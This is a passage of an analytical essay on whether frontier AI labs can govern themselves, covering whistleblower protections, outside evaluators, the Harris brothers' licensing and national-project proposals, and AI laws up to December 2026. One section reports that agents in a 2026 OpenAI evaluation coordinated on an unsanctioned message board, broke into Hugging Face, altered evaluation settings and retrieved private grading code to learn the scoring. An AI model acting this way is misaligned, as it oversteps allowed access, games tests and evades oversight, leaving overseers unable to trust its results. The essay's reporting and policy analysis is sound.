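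OpenAI acted within days, without an order from a court or regulator, but this is limited evidence that a lab can correct itself. The terms appear to date from 2017, and the company changed them only after an employee had risked a fortune and a journalist had exposed them. The secrecy clause had kept the problem hidden from people who might have objected. Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements and removed them in mid-2024.

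Conditions have improved since then, though unevenly. AIWI reports that in January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. AIWI warns that the protection against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 in an index for stating that its agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

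Lab employees who speak up don't always lose their careers. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at DeepMind, still leads a research team there, and two of the former OpenAI employees now work at Anthropic. But all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The much larger letter of July 2026 is weaker evidence about whether employees can safely dissent, because some of the labs' leaders signed it too.

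Protecting the people who report problems won't be enough if managers don't fix those problems. Many of the insiders Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their leaders would act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release new capabilities. The brothers describe a strong temptation to apply a superficial fix and deploy the model without understanding the underlying fault.

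### What officials hear

When a lab ignores its own staff, the government might still step in if it knows what is happening. Harris and Harris claim that some labs keep officials from finding out by using their policy teams, the employees who deal with governments, as a "smokescreen". They say that policy staff and executives choose what information officials receive, and that the researchers and engineers who could correct it are not allowed to speak to officials. The brothers say they heard this complaint privately from dozens of people on both sides.

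During a lab tour, a researcher discreetly took Jeremie aside and urged the brothers to make more ambitious recommendations to the government, including nationalising frontier AI research. Officials who met only the lab's policy team would not have learned that a researcher there held this view.

Companies have ordinary reasons to send officials to a policy team. A researcher may know one project well but be wrong about the rest, give away trade secrets, or present a personal opinion as the company's position. Most large companies control contact with government for these reasons. The practice becomes a smokescreen only if the policy team leaves out things that officials need to know, and the brothers publish no specific fact that a lab withheld this way. Dozens of complaints from both sides make the general pattern believable, but they don't show how serious the omissions were.

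Some of the ignorance also began inside the government. On Limitless, Edouard recalled that in late 2023 the few officials who took AGI seriously feared that saying so would be "career suicide". A year later, he said, the brothers were meeting entire offices that accepted the idea, including one at the Department of Energy. Jeremie complained about officials whose colleagues treated them as experts even though their AI degrees dated from around 2005, before the methods that now drive progress. Better access to researchers would not have helped much if officials did not believe them or were afraid to repeat what they said.

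The 2025 report also notes that the labs do not receive regular intelligence about the threats they face. That may be one reason executives underestimate foreign spies.

### The tests of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

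This is the strongest evidence against self-governance in the record, because OpenAI was responsible for both the agents and the barriers around them. Monitoring also did poorly elsewhere. A speaker in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) said the researchers running an evaluation had never been the first to notice such a problem.

The break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI knowingly traded safety for speed, because containing capable agents is a hard technical problem and a careful lab could fail at it too. Whether OpenAI had taken security seriously beforehand was still debated in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

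OpenAI's response counts in favour of self-governance. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

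But the second pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

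These arrangements partly address the Harrises' complaint about policy teams, because outsiders can now see evidence that a lab's own spokespeople might have left out. They do less to address the complaint about boards, because an evaluator can embarrass a lab but can't stop it from training or releasing a model. The evaluator's access also depends on agreements that the labs entered voluntarily. The arrangements are best seen as a way to inform whoever can intervene.

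METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much that access can reveal. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, and METR's best guess was that this was right. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

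Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily opening itself to such a critical review, which few companies in any industry do. But the review supports the Harrises' argument. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and every lab in the race is working to remove those limits.

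## The outside oversight the Harrises propose, and the objections to it

Outside evaluators can now find problems inside some labs, but they can't make a lab fix them. The Harrises want the government to have that power. In 2024 they proposed an agency that would license the most advanced AI development. In 2025 they turned to a national project in which the government would supervise and protect the labs' work on superintelligence.

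### The case against self-regulation

According to Mowshowitz's summary, the full 2024 plan accepts that self-regulation is better than nothing but expects it to fall short, mainly because of the pressure to race. In a passage quoted by TIME, the plan grants that some labs pay for unprofitable safety and security measures "out of genuine concern". So its complaint is that public safety depends on the goodwill of a few executives.

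Harris and colleagues also warn that investment in capabilities is outpacing work on safeguards, so labs may be unable to handle the dangers of their own systems. Even a well-meaning lab can't keep a promise to control a system if nobody knows how.

Mowshowitz added that self-regulation does nothing about companies that don't want to regulate themselves, and he named Meta and Mistral. Nevo gives another example of an externality in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*: a backdoor that a foreign adversary plants for use in wartime doesn't hurt the company's peacetime profits.

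These arguments show that voluntary rules are too weak, but not that a government licensing agency is the best replacement. An article in Lawfare suggests a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms govern themselves under binding rules that the government can approve or change. Every major frontier lab except xAI already belongs to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the group has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Adding these would bind unwilling companies and let people who understand the technology write the rules. But the labs would still be drafting their own rules, so the system's effectiveness would depend heavily on how often the government overruled them.

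### The 2024 plan

Harris and colleagues begin with measures the executive branch could take within one to three years, because they fear ordinary policymaking would be too slow. An AI Observatory would track frontier AI developments and keep officials informed. A task force from several agencies would oversee interim safeguards for developers, and export controls would limit the spread of advanced chips and other parts of the supply chain.

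It is unclear whether a president could impose all this alone. Mowshowitz reports that the authors named four laws, including the Defense Production Act, that might give the executive enough authority, but warned that these laws might not apply. Their fallback was to ask labs to adopt the safeguards voluntarily, the arrangement they had just called inadequate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* likewise concludes that comprehensive oversight would probably need substantial new legislation.

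The second part of the plan would prepare the government for emergencies. Officials would receive training, agree on the warning signs of an AI incident and write contingency plans. The think tank CNAS (2025) later took a similar view, finding that the government was "playing catch-up" while expertise remained in a handful of companies.

Third, the government would fund safety research, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and develop standards. The Harrises caution that tests can't prove a model lacks a dangerous ability and that a developer can manipulate them. A licensing agency that relied on test results would face both problems.

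Under the fourth part, which looks four or more years ahead, Congress would create that agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration. Developers would need a licence from it to train and deploy models above a certain amount of computing power. Above a higher limit, training would be illegal. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety improved, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. A licence that a lab could lose would be one way to impose the reliable penalty needed in the worked example of the race.

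Companies would also face civil and criminal liability. In an emergency the government could suspend licences or, at the extreme, halt development across the industry, though Mowshowitz notes that companies could sue for their losses if the order proved unjustified. The Harrises wanted officials to urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Edouard told TIME that this was an "extremely challenging recommendation to make" because open source is generally good for the world. But a developer can't take back published weights if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

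Finally, the United States would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and joint supply chain controls with its allies. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why China would sign a treaty while the United States and its allies restricted China's access to chips.

### Breakout timelines and the threshold dispute

The 2024 proposal measures its safety margin by the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matched the current best. Its example aims for 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. The regulator first decides how much warning the government needs, then works out how much computing power people may use without permission.

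A rough calculation, not taken from the plan, shows the principle. The research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. To repeat that training in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, an actor would need hardware that performs about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, that is about 1,100 chips. A regulator who wants 18 months' warning must therefore stop anyone from secretly using more than that. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed, the same chips will finish the training in nine months, and the regulator must cut the limit to about 550 chips to keep 18 months' warning.

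The authors recognised this weakness, writing that algorithmic progress could eventually make it impractical to contain advanced AI by controlling computing power. They suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable. Labs have since also improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

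Mowshowitz supported tiered oversight but thought the plan's example compute thresholds were far too low. Oversight began at 10²³ operations, became stricter at 10²⁴ and turned into a ban at 10²⁵. Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had already used twice that much. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic threshold for a ban. He expected the example thresholds to gravely harm American competitiveness and drive development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain.

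Edouard Harris replied online that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said they showed how to calculate consistent thresholds from the plan's principles, and that any fixed number would soon have been out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction, but said that readers would treat such numbers as a proposal and that the authors should have used numbers they would actually choose.

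Edouard is right about what the plan recommends, but his reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. The low numbers illustrate the plan's method, applied with a long warning period and worst-case assumptions. An equally cautious agency would get similarly strict limits. To allow more development, it would have to accept less warning or more optimistic assumptions, and the plan leaves that choice to the agency.

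### The 2025 turn to a national project

Edouard credits *Situational Awareness*, the manifesto that Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, with the biggest change in official attitudes. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade and that the government would get involved, perhaps even nationalising the research. A congressional commission on relations with China then recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The Harrises studied what such a project would need to work, and many of their recommendations apply even if it never happens.

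Several of these recommendations would give the labs help they can't get elsewhere. The government would regularly share threat intelligence and quickly declassify useful information. The National Security Agency would work directly with every frontier lab on security, alongside private teams that test the labs' defenses by trying to break in. Officials would get direct channels to technical researchers, with legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. These measures address the brothers' complaints about ignorant executives and evasive policy teams, and they would slow research much less than a cap on training.

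Inside a national project, several leaders would have to approve each major decision, such as whether to start a training run likely to produce a weapon. Each leader would represent a different concern, such as strategy, security or control of the AI. At least one full-time expert on loss of control would have some authority over development and report directly to the project's leadership. The project would also need a way to halt if it found a serious security breach, if controlling the AI looked too difficult, or if oversight was at risk of failing.

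The brothers asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own the project. They concluded that if a single department oversaw it, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure facilities and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, thought the government would be bad at running the project from day to day. The brothers therefore want the government to supervise the project and closely monitor security, control and the chain of command while the labs build it. This would give the government a much smaller role than the nationalisation that a researcher had urged on Jeremie during a lab tour.

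Private investors would pay for much of the project. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Investors would keep funding capabilities and earn returns from models that the project could safely sell, while the government paid for security, control and oversight, which the market neglects. Investors would still have a reason to want fast releases, so the government's monitors would need the authority to delay releases.

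The second report differs most from the first on China. The 2024 plan ends with an international agency and a treaty. In 2025 the brothers' top priority is to establish and keep a substantial lead, partly by disrupting Chinese AI projects. They write that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They do want research on chips that could verify a treaty without trust, an idea also in the 2024 plan. In both reports they argue that private incentives won't lead labs to spend enough on safety and security, and that the government must fund alignment research and build its own understanding of frontier AI.

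### The cost to innovation

Harris and colleagues warn that excessive regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness. They were particularly concerned about burdens on small organisations, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Jeremie told GZERO Media that the question was not how to stop AI development, and that safeguards built into software would allow narrowly targeted rules. Mowshowitz reports that Harris and colleagues also accepted some loss of speed. If a lab moves fast partly by leaving the public to bear the risk, any rule that prevents this will slow it down.

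Jeremie complained to VentureBeat that big technology companies were lobbying for light regulation while others demanded "an unrealistic full stop on AI progress". Yet a legal cap close to the level of GPT-4, the example given, would have stopped developers from training larger models until the agency raised it. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt such a cap without an outside shock. He also wondered whether a ban on open models would simply send their developers to Europe.

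Mowshowitz thought the authors had neglected the best objection, that governments regulate badly. Interest groups reshape a careful proposal before it becomes law, and large companies later learn to use the rules to their advantage. He still thought doing nothing would be worse.

The economist Roland Fryer makes a related complaint about recent AI laws in a *WSJ Opinion* piece, as summarised by aritang. He argues that because regulators can't see how risky each company is, uniform rules produce paperwork without revealing anything. Fryer would let companies choose among regulatory tracks designed so that their choices reveal their risk. The 2024 plan had a limited version of this. A developer could volunteer for a stricter tier in return for protection from strict liability, which would make it pay for harm even if it had taken care.

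### Restraint and China

A common objection is that American restraint would let China catch up. Edouard answers that a lead which is routinely stolen is no lead, and this is a strong argument for security rules. The Harrises add that American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, while China has no such restriction. A breakthrough at a private lab might therefore strengthen China before it strengthens the United States.

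The answer is weaker as a defence of slower development. It relies on thefts that outsiders can't confirm, and Mowshowitz found it strange that no stolen model had surfaced. Harris and Harris call Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage". They point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its training more than ten times as efficient with three fairly simple techniques. An American slowdown would give such companies time to catch up even if they stole nothing. Once the labs were secure, America would have a real lead, which it could lose by slowing down.

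The brothers reply that America should secure its labs first and push towards superintelligence only afterwards, because until the labs are secure, faster progress helps China at least as much as America. On this view, secure labs would also have a longer lead, which would give researchers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence, though only if the labs' leaders were willing to give up some of that lead to be careful. The brothers also warn that cumbersome security could itself make America lose the race, and suggest subsidising tools that make secure work more convenient.

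Some politicians think America can win the AI race without giving up safety. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, said America needed to win, but not with "pedal to the metal and no guardrails at all".

### A faster race and concentrated power

A national project might recreate the problem it was meant to solve. Harris and Harris expect China would detect the project from its energy use, speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American effort. They admit that the rivalry could escalate to nuclear war, though they think mutual sabotage is more likely. They also expect pressure to deploy systems before anyone has worked out how to control them, as they say happens at private labs.

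They reply that this is arguably happening already, since China is racing and spying, and that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same reaction. That is a fair point about the danger of doing nothing, but it doesn't show that a national project would be safer. A project that openly set out to disrupt Chinese research could make China more willing to take risks. But combining several American labs would reduce competition among them, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors leads to more investment in safety.

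The brothers also acknowledge that a successful project would give a few people control of a technology that could shape the future of the world. They write that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, and that existing checks and balances weren't designed for this. They think a private lab that built superintelligence would pose the same problem, and that a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would be worst, because no independent institution could restrain it.

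The Harrises look for guidance to the nuclear chain of command, which has to combine fast decisions with democratic accountability. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A nuclear officer can do only a few things with a weapon, while the user of an AI system can ask it for almost anything, and a persuasive AI might manipulate its own supervisors. They leave open how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove a leader who has been compromised. These gaps are serious because the Harrises insist that the checks must exist before the project needs them.

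Separate labs also limit each other's power to some extent, since none of them controls all the best models. A single project would remove that limit, and the government would be supervising a project it badly wanted to succeed. The brothers' proposals for direct access to researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help, but only if the people who heard the warnings were independent enough to act on them.

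### Laws and proposals in December 2026

American law now includes several measures the Harrises favour. Others had proposed similar ones, so the overlap doesn't show that the brothers caused them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, as the 2025 report recommends. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Such reports would give officials some of the information that the observatory proposed in the 2024 plan would collect.

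Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but its law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to outweigh the gain from releasing a major model early. Illinois goes further on verification. Its law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

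The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI blueprint that would write the requirements of these three state laws into federal law and then override the states. The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but states could no longer add stricter ones if those rules proved too weak.

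The federal government has moved closer to licensing through ad hoc measures. An executive order in June 2026 called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

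This gives officials some of the power the 2024 proposal called for, but without the mandate from Congress and published rules that the proposed agency would have had. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so companies and the public can't easily tell whether officials apply the same standard to every lab.

Three major proposals in Congress would strengthen oversight, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the Harrises' licensing agency because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal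 safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

Amodei's September call for a slowdown included independent evaluators inside labs and common safety standards, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Labs might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

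Amodei agrees with the Harrises that someone outside the lab must be able to stop it, and his plan goes beyond checking finished models by including the power to block training. But its waiting period would delay each step without setting a fixed ceiling like the one in the 2024 plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios. A leading lab could benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to afford. Whether these rules had that effect would depend largely on how many companies they covered and whether the labs they were meant to restrain helped write them.
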